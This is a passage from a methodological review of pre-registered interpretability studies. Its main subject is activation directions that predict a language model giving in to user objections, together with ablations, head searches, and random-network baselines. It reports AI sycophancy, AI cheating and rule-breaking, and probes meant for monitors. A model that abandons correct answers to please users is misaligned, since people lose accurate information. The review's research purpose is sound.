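| Llama-3.2-1B | Yes | 84 | 0.569 | 0.559 | Fail |
| Llama-3.2-3B | No | 84 | 0.655 | 0.603 | Fail |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 84 | 0.710 | 0.602 | Pass |

No model below 7B passed, and all three models at 7B or above did. The Qwen scores stay near 0.62 from 1.5B to 3B, jump at 7B and drop at 14B. The researchers suggest that the 14B model may have scored lower because it flipped less often, which left fewer examples for fitting the direction. The Llama scores rise steadily with size, but the three Llama models are not independent tests of scale, because Meta made the 1B and 3B models by pruning the 8B model and training them to imitate larger models.

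Each AUROC in the table comes from the model's best layer, while the chance threshold appears to describe one layer at a time. The researchers used the same rule for attention heads, where each head's threshold depends only on that head's shuffled scores. If a model had 28 independent layers with no signal, the best layer would score about two standard deviations above the average, which is where the threshold is set. The Llama-1B score is only 0.010 above its threshold, which is poor evidence of any signal even allowing for correlation between layers, although the researchers write that a weak signal is present at every scale.

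Choosing the layer can't have produced the three passes by chance alone. If the shuffled scores average about 0.5, all three passing scores are more than 3.5 standard deviations above that average. The choice of layer matters more for the 0.70 mark, which Llama-8B cleared by 0.010 and Qwen-14B by 0.020. The shuffled scores had a standard deviation of roughly 0.05 for both models, so either model could easily fall below the mark in a repeat of the study.

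### What happened when they removed the direction

Aamir and Bin Adil ran three ablations, including a negative control on a direction that had failed the gate. They removed the direction at every layer, so the choice of layer couldn't inflate the results, and they tested the models on held-out questions.

| Model | Gate AUROC | Questions | Flip rate before | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
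| Qwen-1.5B | 0.632 | 97 | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Qwen-7B | 0.778 | 150 | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |
| Llama-8B | 0.710 | 177 | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |

In Qwen-7B, removing the direction prevented only about a quarter of the flips, but the reduction is about 2.7 standard errors from zero and would still be significant after correcting for three tests. Abandonments also fell slightly, from 2.0% to 1.5%, so the model was keeping its answers and not just avoiding the question. This is the study's best evidence that a direction matters for behaviour.

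The researchers also argue that the margin by which a direction clears 0.70 predicts whether removing it will change behaviour. Three ablations are too few to establish that, and the estimated effects aren't in the order the margins predict. Removing the direction that failed in Qwen-1.5B reduced flips by more than removing the one that passed in Llama-8B.

The argument also relies on contrasting a significant result with two that weren't significant. *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”* (Gelman, 2005) shows why this can mislead. With a standard error of 10 for each, an effect of 25 is significant and an effect of 10 is not, but the difference of 15 has a standard error of about 14 and so isn't significant. Here, the difference between the two Qwen models is 2.7 points, with a standard error of 2.7. The interval for Qwen-1.5B includes a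 reduction of 4.8 points, so the negative control doesn't rule out an effect as large as the one in Qwen-7B.

The difference between Qwen-7B and Llama-8B is clearer, at 6.2 points with a standard error of 2.5. But those models come from different families, and their AUROCs differ by 0.068, which is about one standard error. So something other than the quality of the direction could explain why only one ablation worked.

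The software is one possible reason. To remove a direction, the researchers had to generate text with a different program from the one they used for the behavioural tests. Llama-8B fell into repetitive loops in 13% of episodes with that program, compared with under 1% normally. The loops were equally common whether or not the direction was removed, so they don't bias the comparison, but the model was not behaving as it had in the rest of the study.

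Llama-8B may also give in through a mechanism that a single direction doesn't capture. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) copied the outputs of the same model's individual attention heads, the parallel units inside an attention module, from before an objection to after it. When the user expressed doubt without proposing an answer, the model relied on largely different heads than when the user named one. Several of the heads specific to doubt encoded the model's original correct answer, which suggests that they suppress it. The suppressed answer changes with every question, so the suppression need not leave a direction common to all questions.

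A fourth ablation, on Qwen-14B, would have helped. The plan required it because the model passed the gate, but the researchers postponed it under a spending limit that was also in the plan. They have recorded their prediction that it will show no effect, so a large reduction in flips would count against their account.

### The best of 784 heads

The researchers also searched individual attention heads for a signal, with good reason. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) had reported that steering a few heads reduced flips in a 3B Llama model from 51.7% to 25.0%, while random directions in the heads reduced them only to 42.7%. Steering the residual stream did no better than those random directions.

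Aamir and Bin Adil registered the hypothesis that a head might pass the gate in a model whose residual stream failed it. They scored every head and added a third condition, a max-statistic threshold that the best head would exceed in only 5% of shuffles.

| Model | Heads | Best layer, residual stream | Best head | Max-statistic threshold | Heads above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-0.5B | 336 | 0.678 | 0.742 | 0.742 | 0 |
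| Qwen-1.5B | 336 | 0.632 | 0.677 | 0.678 | 0 |
| Qwen-3B | 576 | 0.617 | 0.706 | 0.700 | 3 |
| Qwen-7B | 784 | 0.778 | 0.840 | 0.821 | 12 |
| Qwen-14B | 1,920 | 0.720 | 0.800 | 0.781 | 4 |
| Llama-1B | 512 | 0.569 | 0.645 | 0.649 | 0 |
| Llama-3B | 672 | 0.655 | 0.650 | 0.655 | 0 |
| Llama-8B | 1,024 | 0.710 | 0.716 | 0.701 | 6 |

The best head beat the residual stream in seven of the eight models. The paper reports all eight, but its tables show Llama-3B as an exception. Without the max-statistic threshold, this would look like evidence that heads carry a clearer signal. In Qwen-0.5B, for example, the best head's 0.742 is well above 0.70, but the best of 336 heads scores about that high in 5% of shuffles.

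Only Qwen-3B met the registered hypothesis, by a margin of 0.006. Its three successful heads were in layers 2, 29 and 35 of 36, and the researchers attributed them to noise. That seems right, because five models had failed in the residual stream, and with a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one would be up to 23%.

The registered gate also rejected heads that probably carried a signal. As in the residual stream, a score had to be two standard deviations above the average of that head's own shuffled scores. For the best head in Qwen-7B, this set a threshold of 0.924, far above the 0.821 needed to correct for searching all 784 heads. The shuffled scores for many heads were not normally distributed, so the standard deviation was a poor guide to how often high scores would occur by chance. The best head's large spread probably came mostly from very low scores, because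 in 95% of the shuffles no head scored above 0.821.

The researchers kept the registered verdict as their main result and also reported that, without the faulty rule, Qwen-7B, Qwen-14B and Llama-8B would pass as well. All three had already passed in the residual stream, so the hypothesis would still fail.

### Pairs that differ in the objection

Comparing flips and holds within the same question removes differences between questions but introduces another confound. Each question received only one objection of each type, so a flip and a hold on the same question always followed different types of objection. The researchers confirmed this for all 1,499 pairs. The direction could therefore partly distinguish an emotional appeal from simple doubt.

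The heads in the first layer are evidence of this. They have done very little processing and can't yet represent whether the model is about to give in. But in Qwen-7B, 57% of them exceeded their own chance thresholds, compared with 25% of heads in the middle third of the network.

The study's behavioural results suggest how large the confound could be. On 64 questions, Qwen-7B flipped after either simple doubt or an emotional appeal but not both, and on 49 of them it flipped after simple doubt. A direction that only distinguished those two types of objection would score the flip above the non-flip on 77% of these questions. In Llama-8B, where emotional appeals were more effective, the figure would be 70% (45 of 64). These comparisons cover only one of the six pairs of objection types, so the percentages don't estimate the whole AUROC, but they show that a score above 0.70 needn't reflect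 a decision to give in. The chance threshold doesn't rule out this confound, because shuffling the labels also breaks the link between objection type and outcome.

After noticing the problem, the researchers fitted a separate direction within each type and compared the results. All the cosine similarities were positive, ranging from 0.10 to 0.50 in Qwen-7B. The researchers conclude that the main direction does not mainly detect objection types. However, the same questions appear under all four types, so the separate directions could resemble each other because they all pick out questions on which the model is easily swayed. The separate directions' similarity to the main direction, between 0.28 and 0.81 across the eight models, is better evidence because the main direction holds the question constant. But the directions in that comparison still come from the same episodes and share some noise.

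A future study could avoid the confound by using several wordings of the same type with each question. The wordings would still have to differ, because a model that always picks its most likely next token gives the same reply to the same prompt. But researchers could then compare a flip and a hold that both followed the same type of wording, such as an emotional appeal.

Reading the activations after the reply would make the task easier but change what the direction measures. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong et al., 2025) used difference-in-means directions to separate agreement with false claims from agreement with true ones, with AUROCs above 0.97. The activations were read at the end of the sentence, after the model had processed the agreement. A high score there is compatible with a weak signal before the reply, and it wouldn't help a monitor that had to act before the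 model answered.

### Predictions about behaviour

One of Aamir and Bin Adil's registered predictions, that objections would do more harm than good in models of every size, failed outright. They compared the flip rate, the share of correct answers that became wrong, with the recovery rate, the share of wrong answers that became correct. In Qwen-0.5B the flip rate was five times the recovery rate, but in Qwen-7B the two were nearly equal (18.3% and 19.4%), and in Qwen-14B the recovery rate was higher. In the Llama models, the ratio of flip rate to recovery rate fell from 3.6 at 1B to 1.0 at 8B.

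The researchers infer that asking a 7B or 8B model to double-check its answer is roughly neutral. That holds only if the model is right about half the time. Suppose it answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and an objection leads it to change 20% of its correct answers to wrong ones and 20% of its wrong answers to correct ones. Objecting to every answer would then lose 16 correct answers and gain 4.

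In the September study, emotional appeals had been much more effective than simple doubt on Llama-1B. Only the emotional appeal caused a flip on 32 questions, and only simple doubt did on 8. The researchers had specified this comparison before they had the final labels, and the difference was highly significant. It also disappeared when they used five wordings of each type and more questions, with counts of 30 and 35. They conclude that the first result was due to the two particular sentences used and doesn't hold for emotional appeals and doubt in general. Specifying the comparison in advance couldn't have prevented this, because the plan tested only one sentence of each type.

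The reverse pattern in Qwen-1.5B, where simple doubt was more effective than emotional appeals, did hold with the new wordings and also appeared in Qwen-7B. In Llama-8B, emotional appeals were more effective. Three of the four planned models therefore gave significant results in the predicted direction.

### Problems with the measurements

Three of the five sets of new wordings unexpectedly led to abandonment in 25% to 30% of episodes, compared with 0.9% for the original sentences. Those wordings didn't ask the model to reconsider, and models often responded to the user's premise instead of the question. For instance, when a user said that the model's friends disagreed, a model might reply that it had no friends.

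Aamir and Bin Adil did not change the wordings, because doing so after seeing the responses would have defeated the purpose of the plan. They regraded the abandonments and found that between 50% and 99% of them, depending on the model, were objections to the premise. This did not affect the flip counts. But counting every abandonment as giving in would have reversed the comparison for Qwen-1.5B, making emotional appeals look more effective than simple doubt, though not by a significant margin.

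Numerical precision also changed the labels. Before the main runs, the researchers tested one model with 32-bit numbers and with two 16-bit formats, which are faster and more common. They required 95% agreement with the 32-bit labels and got 88.4% and 89.6%, so they used 32-bit numbers throughout. Rounding changed about one label in ten, which is more than the ablation's 4.8-point effect. Random label changes would partly cancel when comparing conditions, but if one condition had used 16-bit numbers and the other 32-bit, the difference in precision could have produced the effect.

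*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) also found that outputs differed across 12 combinations of graphics processor, number of processors and batch size, even when the model always chose its most likely next token. The paper recommends 32-bit numbers for reproducibility. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) describes a correction that makes outputs at different precisions more similar. The correction adds less than 4% to running time on one type of processor, but it doesn't guarantee identical text.

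Aamir and Bin Adil list their departures from the plan. They increased the number of shuffles for the attention heads from 20 to 200, which made the heads' threshold more reliable, and dropped four exploratory positions for reading activations. They had also planned to start only if their two text-generation programs gave equivalent results. When that check failed, they went ahead but required both sides of every ablation to use the same program. Without that rule, the repetitive loops in Llama-8B would have appeared on only one side of the comparison.

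## How have other predictions about activations fared when fixed in advance?

In 2026, several researchers besides Aamir and Bin Adil also committed to predictions about activations before testing them, and most of their main predictions failed. They failed for different reasons, and some of the failures are more informative about the measuring method than about the model.

### The branch a model rejects

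*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) tested whether a model's activations contain information about where the option it rejects would have led. Each prompt gave Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight Google model, an abstract maze described as a list of rules connecting arbitrary labels, with two branches and rewards at the ends. The model answered with one letter, A or B. A probe used the activation just before that letter to predict which of six candidate labels was two steps along the branch the model was about to reject.

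The mazes came in pairs with the same best choice but different rejected branches. A pair counted as correct only if the probe was right on both mazes, so guessing would get about 2.8% of pairs right (1/6 × 1/6). Sion's registered criterion was stricter than beating chance, requiring the probe to outperform four simpler methods with the 95% interval for each difference entirely above zero. Sion froze the trained probe and scored it once on a locked test set with 293 usable pairs.

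| Simpler method | Its accuracy | Probe (0.020) minus this method, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average embedding of the prompt's tokens | 0.000 | +0.020 (+0.007 to +0.038) |
| Same probe trained on shuffled targets | 0.020 | 0.000 (−0.021 to +0.020) |
| Seven text features plus the model's answer | 0.195 | −0.174 (−0.220 to −0.129) |
| Identifying four other labels and guessing between the remaining two | 0.020 | +0.001 (−0.016 to +0.020) |

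The probe got about 6 pairs right, while the method that used only text features and the model's answer got about 57. Three of the four comparisons failed, and so did the prediction. The result was not surprising, because the same probe had scored 0.030 on development data, against 0.156 for the text method. Sion kept to the plan despite those earlier scores.

Sion then looked for the cause of the failure in the development data and labelled all further analysis exploratory. The probe had represented each candidate label by the average embedding of its tokens, without any context. With that representation, it couldn't reliably identify even labels stated in the prompt, such as the first state on the chosen branch. The failed test therefore provided almost no information about the model. Before the locked test, Sion had required evidence that the model could solve the mazes, but no similar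 evidence that the probe worked.

A better probe used the activations recorded where the model read each label, and had an accuracy of up to 0.69 on pairs. But the second step had only two labels, one on each branch, so anyone who knew the chosen one could infer the other. A control that made this inference scored 0.818. Sion had already written and hashed a protocol for testing the better probe, but abandoned it before generating any test data because even a perfect score would have been ambiguous.

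In a redesigned maze, the rejected branch split into two paths of equal length, one leading to a reward and the other to a dead end. The two paths swapped places within each pair of mazes, and the probe had to predict which one led to the reward. Sion first planned to compare the share of pairs with two correct predictions against 0.25. But a method that always switches its answer between the two mazes gets both right half the time, even if it has no information about where the reward is. In a simulation of such predictions, the planned test wrongly indicated a signal in every dataset, so Sion replaced the test before recording any activations for the new mazes.

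This time the probe also had to pass a check on the chosen branch by naming a label with an accuracy of at least 0.80. It failed on the first dataset, with 0.399, and passed with 0.886 after Sion added training data and picked a better layer. Its accuracy was 0.521 on the rejected branch, where chance is 0.5 (p = 0.18), and 0.756 on the chosen branch.

The activations might therefore carry more information about the branch a model takes than about the one it rejects. In 25 groups of mazes where Sion could compare the two directly, the gap was 0.26, with an interval of 0.12 to 0.40. Sion treats this as an untested hypothesis, even though the interval excludes zero. The comparison came from a small subset selected after the main analysis, and the order of the rules, which affects what the label activations contain, was controlled only for the rejected branch. A fair test would need the same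 rule order and the same checks for both branches. It would also need new mazes, because the interval comes from the data that suggested the hypothesis.

Sion also decided against a confirmatory test of the weak signal on the rejected branch. If the true accuracy was only 0.02 above chance, a test with 600 groups of mazes would have had about a 35% chance of detecting the signal. Failing to detect it would have been only weak evidence against it, but could have been mistaken for a registered refutation.

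### Emotions in larger and tuned models

*The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) compared the 2, 9 and 27 billion parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2, each before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. For each of 171 emotions, Hollowell averaged the activations over stories about that emotion and subtracted the average over all stories.

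The first principal component of the resulting 171 vectors roughly orders emotions by valence, from unpleasant to pleasant. The second roughly orders them by arousal, from calm to excited. Hollowell measured how much of the variation each component accounts for and how well it correlates with human ratings of 45 emotions.

Most registered measures had a floor, the smallest change that would count as an effect. For example, instruction tuning reduced the second component's share of the variance by 0.32 percentage points, with a p-value of about 2 in 10 billion. Hollowell recorded no effect because the floor was 1 percentage point.

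| Registered question | Floor | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the first component's share of variance rise with model size? | 1.0 point | −4.9 points before tuning, −4.6 after | Reversed |
| Does the arousal correlation rise with model size? | 0.15 | +0.17 and +0.22 (p = 0.24 and 0.20) | Not established |
| Does tuning raise the valence correlation? | 0.15 | +0.056 | Right direction, below the floor |
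| Does tuning raise the arousal correlation? | 0.15 | −0.083 | Wrong direction, below the floor |
| Do two models match more closely if only tuning separates them than if size does? | None | The two ranges overlap | Not confirmed |
| Do models sort emotions into similar families? | Agreement of 0.51 | 0.53 to 0.81 in nine comparisons | Held |

The reversal is well supported for these six models. The share fell at every step in size, both before and after tuning, and the total drop was about 39 standard errors. The evidence is weaker for an effect of size itself, because Google trained the two smaller models to imitate a larger one and trained the largest from scratch.

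The arousal result shows that registering a test can lock in a flawed analysis but can also discourage researchers from presenting unregistered results as findings. Hollowell's registered test treated the correlations in different models as independent, although they all used the same 45 emotions. This made the test about four times too conservative. An unregistered bootstrap that allowed for the overlap gave p-values of about 1 in 100,000 before tuning and 1 in a million after. Hollowell could have emphasized those p-values but described the rise as a lead to follow up instead of a finding.

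Another registered check supports that restraint. The plan was to read each model two-thirds of the way through its layers. In the smallest model, that point falls between layers 17 and 18, and Hollowell had named layer 17 as the main choice and layer 18 as the alternative. With layer 18, the rise before tuning shrinks from 0.168 to 0.012. The rise after tuning shrinks to 0.119, but the bootstrap still supports it.

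Hollowell sorts the analyses into three kinds. *Registered* means that the measure, predicted direction and floor were fixed before any data from the comparison existed. *Pre-stated* means that a hash or dated filing fixed the plan after the registered work but before the analysis ran. Everything else is *unregistered*. Hollowell settled some details of even the registered tests after extracting the activations, when each model's values were already available. One was the decision to test only the smallest model against the largest. The paper discloses these late choices, which hardly matter for a drop of 39 standard errors but could matter for a result near a threshold.

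In both 27B models, the vectors began to point towards their own emotion words at layer 23 of 46, where the typical word entered the top 10,000 of 256,000 tokens. The pattern of similarities among emotions settled into nearly its later form at the same layer. Hollowell then set two stricter tests of this coincidence and labelled them pre-stated. One test required the words to reach the top 1,000 or top 100, which they did only at layers 29 and 34 respectively, outside the window that would have counted as a match. In the other test, one model matched and the other did not, because they crossed the threshold a fifth of a layer apart and rounding put only one crossing inside the window.

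Another pre-stated test succeeded. A rotation and rescaling from the smallest untuned model's vectors to the largest's, fitted on four-fifths of the emotions, matched every held-out emotion to its own vector. But when Hollowell built the two sets of vectors from different story topics, a simple word count matched emotions about as well. The success may therefore depend a lot on the stories' vocabulary.

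### Hidden digits and four kinds of status

Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, asked whether models work out intermediate values that they never write down. The main subject was Ouro-1.4B, a model that runs its layers up to four times before it answers. Merin gives every analysis a status and an outcome:

| Status | What Merin had fixed |
|---|---|
| Pre-registered | Thresholds and verdicts, frozen in a commit before the run |
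| Rule before running | A rule for reading a post hoc analysis, written before its result |
| Exploratory | A decision rule in the code before the data, but no frozen registration |
| Pilot | No decision rule, because the run served to design a later study |

Other analyses are post hoc and had no rule. The labels separate cases that would be grouped together if analyses were only called registered or exploratory. A rule written before the run still prevents a researcher from reinterpreting the result, even if earlier results prompted the analysis. The commits went into a private repository, and Merin also uploaded nearly all of them to GitHub before the runs. For five studies, though, Merin could not recover the time of the first run, so the order of events is harder to check.

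One pre-registered test couldn't be scored because its sanity check failed. Merin wanted to know whether a probe could find an intermediate value at the last token of a maths question. As a check, the probe also had to read the last digit of the largest number in the question. It was right 40.8% of the time, the same as always guessing the most common digit. Since the probe couldn't read a digit that the model had certainly received, its failure to find a computed value wouldn't show that the value was absent.

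That failure led to the study's clearest success. Merin made ten copies of each question, differing only in a single digit, and subtracted their average activation from each copy's activation. This removes whatever the copies share, such as topic and wording. A probe trained on the remaining differences read the digit with an accuracy of 0.92 to 0.97 in Ouro-1.4B, where chance is 0.10. An ordinary probe, which uses one prompt at a time, reached only 0.15 to 0.23. The digit was present at the last token after all, but variation between questions obscured it.

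The first version of this *minimal-pair* result was exploratory, so Merin registered a replication in a second model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. For the replication to succeed, the minimal-pair probe had to average at least 0.80, the ordinary probe could not exceed 0.30, and a stronger single-prompt decoder could not exceed 0.40. Doubling the number of training templates also could not improve the ordinary probe by more than 0.05. All four conditions held. The minimal-pair probe averaged 0.88, and the ordinary probe never exceeded 0.14. The result also replicated in Qwen2.5-7B. In Ouro-2.6B the average was 0.79, so Merin recorded a mixed result, although 0.79 and 0.80 are practically the same.

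Going from one pass through the layers to four raised Ouro-1.4B's accuracy on 200 standard maths problems by 16.5 percentage points. Merin predicted at least half that gain, 8.25 points, on variants of the problems with new names and numbers. The gain was 6.4 points, with an interval of 3.4 to 10.0. Merin labelled this result "unclear", which is accurate because the interval includes 8.25.

An earlier failure can also influence a pre-registered pass mark. In problems with the answer a + b − c, Merin tested whether the unwritten sum a + b was easier to read than comparable combinations such as a − b. The lead was 0.118, short of the registered 0.15. For the next study, Merin used new problems, tougher comparisons and a different scoring method, and lowered the pass mark to 0.025. The lead was 0.075, which passes the new mark but would have failed the old one. The second test is valid because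 Merin set its mark before collecting the new data. But a reader who saw only that study would not know that passing it supports a more modest claim than the first test would have.

Merin's registered checks on known cases also exposed a faulty test, which compared addition problems with subtraction problems to see whether the activations followed the operation. Merin tried it just before a model wrote an intermediate result, when the value is certainly present, and the test failed to detect it. A probe at that point could read almost any function of the two numbers with near-perfect accuracy, so accuracy could not distinguish the right function from the others. Merin switched to comparing shares of variance, froze the new test and checked it on fresh cases, where it worked. In small transformers, though, it later gave one false alarm in 270 simulated datasets, which made it non-specific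 by Merin's own rule.

### A reversed prediction about curvature

The clearest failure was a prediction about *holonomy*, a measure of curvature. If you carry an arrow from the North Pole to the equator, a quarter of the way round the globe along the equator, and back to the pole without turning it, the arrow returns at a right angle to its starting direction because the surface is curved. On a flat sheet, it would return pointing in its original direction.

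In *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, Richards (2026) did something similar in Gemma 2 2B. Richards moved an activation at layer 12 around a tiny circle and tracked how the next layer transformed two reference arrows along the way. If the layer acted the same way at every point on the circle, the arrows would return unchanged. The holonomy score is the arrows' rotation divided by the area of the circle.

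Richards defined the plane of each circle with two directions from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, where an entry is active if it contributes to the activation being studied. The hypothesis was that meaningful directions would have more curvature, so planes built from two active entries should score at least 25% higher than planes built from one active and one inactive entry.

Across 390 passages, they scored about 25% lower, with a 95% interval of 14% to 36%. On a logarithmic scale, the difference was −0.294, with an interval of −0.440 to −0.149. They also scored lower in all six versions of the comparison that Richards reports, including both levels at which the planes were matched for size.

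Richards had defined a prediction as falsified if the whole interval lay below the threshold for a 25% increase, so quite different results could count as falsified. Richards also predicted that larger magnitudes, meaning activations that reach further into the plane, would raise the score. The estimate was −0.094, with an interval from −0.227 to +0.039. This prediction also counted as falsified, although the result is compatible with no effect. A third prediction, that scores would rise from random planes to mixed ones to fully active ones, received no verdict because the random planes were too different in size to compare fairly with the rest. Under the plan, such a comparison counted as undefined.

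The planned analysis also could not establish why the main result reversed. Richards had chosen the most strongly active pair of entries for each passage, so the groups differed in activation strength as well as in the number of active entries. After freezing the plan, Richards examined stretching and shearing, which the method allows in addition to rotation. Differences in overall distortion accounted for about 40% of the variation in the gap between the two kinds of plane, so the reversal might come partly from how the method responds to distortion. Richards concludes only that this method gives lower scores for these planes, and rejects the interpretation that meaning reduces curvature.

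### Two predictions of absence

A project on toy transformers, with 0.3 to 13 million parameters, tested the hypothesis that a feature appears in the residual stream only if predicting the next token requires it. The researcher trained models on seven kinds of sequence, from board games to Bach, and publicly committed predictions for two of the seven kinds before training.

In the first of these, the model predicted a path through a maze one step at a time. The next step depends only on the current cell and the goal, so the activations should no longer have contained information about the starting cell. The researcher predicted that a probe for the starting cell would be at most 0.10 more accurate on the trained model than on an untrained one. The difference was 0.15, with an accuracy of 0.20 on the trained model and 0.05 on the untrained one.

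The researcher revised the hypothesis to say that models also copy early input forward whether or not they need it, then tested it on old web-server logs. The revised hypothesis predicted that the size of the first response in a session would be readable from the activations, and it was, by a margin of 0.17. It also predicted that a running count of large responses would not be readable, because the model would have to compute it. However, the count was readable by a margin of 0.29, which fell to 0.22 when the researcher controlled for position in the session, a control added afterwards.

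The researcher counts the maze and web-server results as two successes for the copying idea. But the idea came from the maze result, so only the web-server result tests it. The researcher gave the idea a roughly 40% chance of surviving the next serious test, and gave the same odds that critics are right to say it merely restates how transformers work.

### What the failures had in common

The table compares the main predictions and asks whether the measuring method had worked on a case with a known answer.

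| Study | Prediction | Result | Did the method work on a known case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sion | Rejected branch is readable beyond simpler methods | Failed | No, it missed labels stated in the prompt |
| Hollowell | First component's share rises with size | Reversed | Yes, it reproduced earlier vectors for one model |
| Merin, first probe | Intermediate value is readable at the last token | Unscorable | No, it missed a digit in the question |
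| Merin, minimal pairs | Copied digit is present but hard to read | Held in two further models, just short in a third | Yes, the digit was in the question |
| Richards | Active planes have more curvature | Reversed | Partly, it passed synthetic checks but may respond to distortion |
| Toy transformers | Unneeded features are absent | Failed twice | Yes, it reproduced a known result for the board game Othello |

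When a method can't detect a known case, its failure to find something new is almost no evidence that the thing is absent. Fixing the plan in advance doesn't solve this problem, and may make the failure look more conclusive than it is. The toy-model failures are easier to interpret because those predictions said something would be absent. Finding the starting cell with a probe refutes the claim that it is missing, while failing to find it may only mean that the probe is poor.

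Low sensitivity usually pulls a result towards zero, so it doesn't explain a reversal, where the effect is large and precise but has the opposite sign to the one predicted. In those cases either the theory was wrong or the measure responded to something else, and Richards's result could have either explanation.

Wrong chance levels are another recurring problem. Sion set chance at 0.25 without accounting for the dependence between paired answers, and the capitulation study based its threshold for attention heads on an assumption of normality that didn't hold.

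For nearly every failed prediction, a more favorable analysis was also available. Without making up any numbers, Sion could have reported the 0.69 from the better probe, Hollowell the bootstrap for arousal, and Merin only the study with the lowered pass mark.

### Counting failures is not measuring a false-positive rate

These studies can't support the conclusion that most published findings about activations would fail a registered test, because a list of failed predictions isn't enough to calculate a false-positive rate, which is the share of non-existent effects that researchers report as real.

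Suppose researchers register 100 predictions, of which 20 are true. If their tests confirm 60% of the true predictions and 5% of the false ones, 12 true predictions and 4 false ones will succeed. Now suppose 60 of the 100 are true but the tests confirm only 23% of them. About 14 true predictions and 2 false ones will succeed. Both cases produce 84 failures, the first mainly because the theories were wrong and the second mainly because the tests were weak. The false-positive rate is 5% in both, and we can't infer the rate in unregistered work from either case.

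These studies are also a self-selected sample. As with registered reports in psychology, researchers who pre-register may choose riskier hypotheses, and others may have filed a private plan and then dropped the project. The sample is also narrow, since all four named studies have a single author and three of them examined only Gemma models.

How to count the predictions is also arbitrary. Hollowell registered 22 comparisons on the same six models, many of them related, while Richards registered three predictions. Counting every comparison equally would make the total mostly reflect results about emotions in Gemma 2. Counting only each study's main prediction would leave out successes such as Merin's registered test of two-step recall. Merin asked the model for the capital of the country containing a given city. Replacing the part of the activation that represented the unwritten country with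 the part for another country changed the answer to the other country's capital in 79% of pairs.

*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) includes a pre-specified test and a positive probe result, but it isn't a registered success for a prediction about activations. The pre-specified test measured the model's replies, and found that repeatedly rejecting Gemma 3 27B's answers made them sound more frustrated to another model acting as judge. Emotion probes on the activations also predicted later rule-breaking, with the odds rising by about 31% for each standard deviation. But this was a secondary analysis, and the researchers added some of its controls while analysing the data.

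A useful estimate would have to start from published claims instead of volunteers. Researchers could randomly sample directions reported in the literature and register one test of each on new data, with enough cases to detect an effect of the size originally claimed. They would also need to check each method first on a case where the answer is known, and publish every outcome.

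## What does a high held-out AUROC leave unproved?

Suppose the cheating direction had scored 0.95 on the new transcripts instead of 0.52, in a comparison fixed in advance. That score would show that the activations contain information that predicts cheating on tasks of this kind, but not that this information influences whether the model cheats. Barez and colleagues point out that later layers may never use a property that a probe can read. The score also would not show that training put the information there, because even a network with random weights passes on a lot of information about its input.

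### A dead salmon and an untrained network

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found voxels in the fish that appeared to respond to the task. These matches arose by chance, because the analysis tested many voxels and did not correct for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment on BERT, an early language model from Google, with random numbers in place of its trained weights. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews and averaged the activations over each sentence. At every layer, they correlated the principal components of these averages with whether the review was positive or negative, and some correlations had p-values below 0.05. A simple probe also predicted the sentiment better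 than chance under cross-validation.

The correlations have the same flaw as the salmon result. A search over many layers and components will turn up some correlations by chance, just as the best of 60 uninformative layers can look informative. The Bonferroni correction, a standard remedy, divides the p-value threshold by the number of tests. The researchers deliberately made no such correction and do not expect their correlations to remain significant after one.

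The probe's accuracy needs another explanation, because it came from sentences outside the fitting data. The likely reason is that a random network still receives the words. In the simplest case, each word v has a random vector e(v), and the activation h is the average of these vectors over the sentence. The score along a direction w is then

w · h = Σ (share of the sentence that is word v) × (w · e(v)),

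which is a weighted word count. A probe can learn a negative weight for "awful" and a positive one for "superb" from the labelled reviews, although the network has learned nothing about either word. Random layers blur this information but don't erase it.

Researchers have to keep the labels and randomise the network's weights to find out what training contributed to a probe's AUROC. Shuffling the labels wouldn't show this, because it also breaks the link between words and sentiment. The probe would still score higher on the real labels than on shuffled ones, even if training had contributed nothing.

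### Comparing a model with 100 random ones

*Dead Salmons* turns this comparison into a formal test. The test scores the trained model, then repeats the whole analysis 100 times, randomising the model's weights each time. The p-value follows the same formula as in a permutation test, with random networks in place of shuffled labels.

They first applied the test to sentiment in 1,000 sentences. Every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was significantly better than the random networks at the 5% level, because at least five of the 100 random networks did as well at each layer. The trained model's advantage did grow in later layers, so training may have added something there.

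For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random networks. Knowing a word's identity makes its part of speech much easier to predict, and random layers preserve that information.

In a third test, the researchers used probes on Pythia-160M, a small open model, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. This time they kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer, and randomised only the layers. A probe explained about 45% of the variation in location from the embeddings alone and about 38% after all the random layers. The trained layers did better, and by the end of the network their lead was about 25 times the spread of the random scores. Training the layers had therefore added geographical information, but if the researchers had compared the trained layers' score only with zero, they would have attributed to the layers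 much that was already in the embeddings.

Other studies have found very different contributions from training:

- In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), probes on a molecule-design network scored 0.581 for drug-likeness before training and 0.586 after it.
- In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a study of memorised text, an untrained Pythia-70M gave an average effect of 0.188, compared with 0.323 for the trained model.
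- In *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), a search for meaningful features in three language models scored 0.60 to 0.68 with random weights and 0.76 to 0.84 with trained ones.

Researchers can also pre-register this comparison. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (Modgil, 2026) set three criteria for whether a network trained to predict two-dimensional fluid flow organised its activations around physical quantities better than an untrained one. The trained network failed all three. Energy would have been a useless test, because a direction in the untrained network already tracked it with a correlation of 0.948. Energy is half the average squared velocity, and velocity was the network's input.

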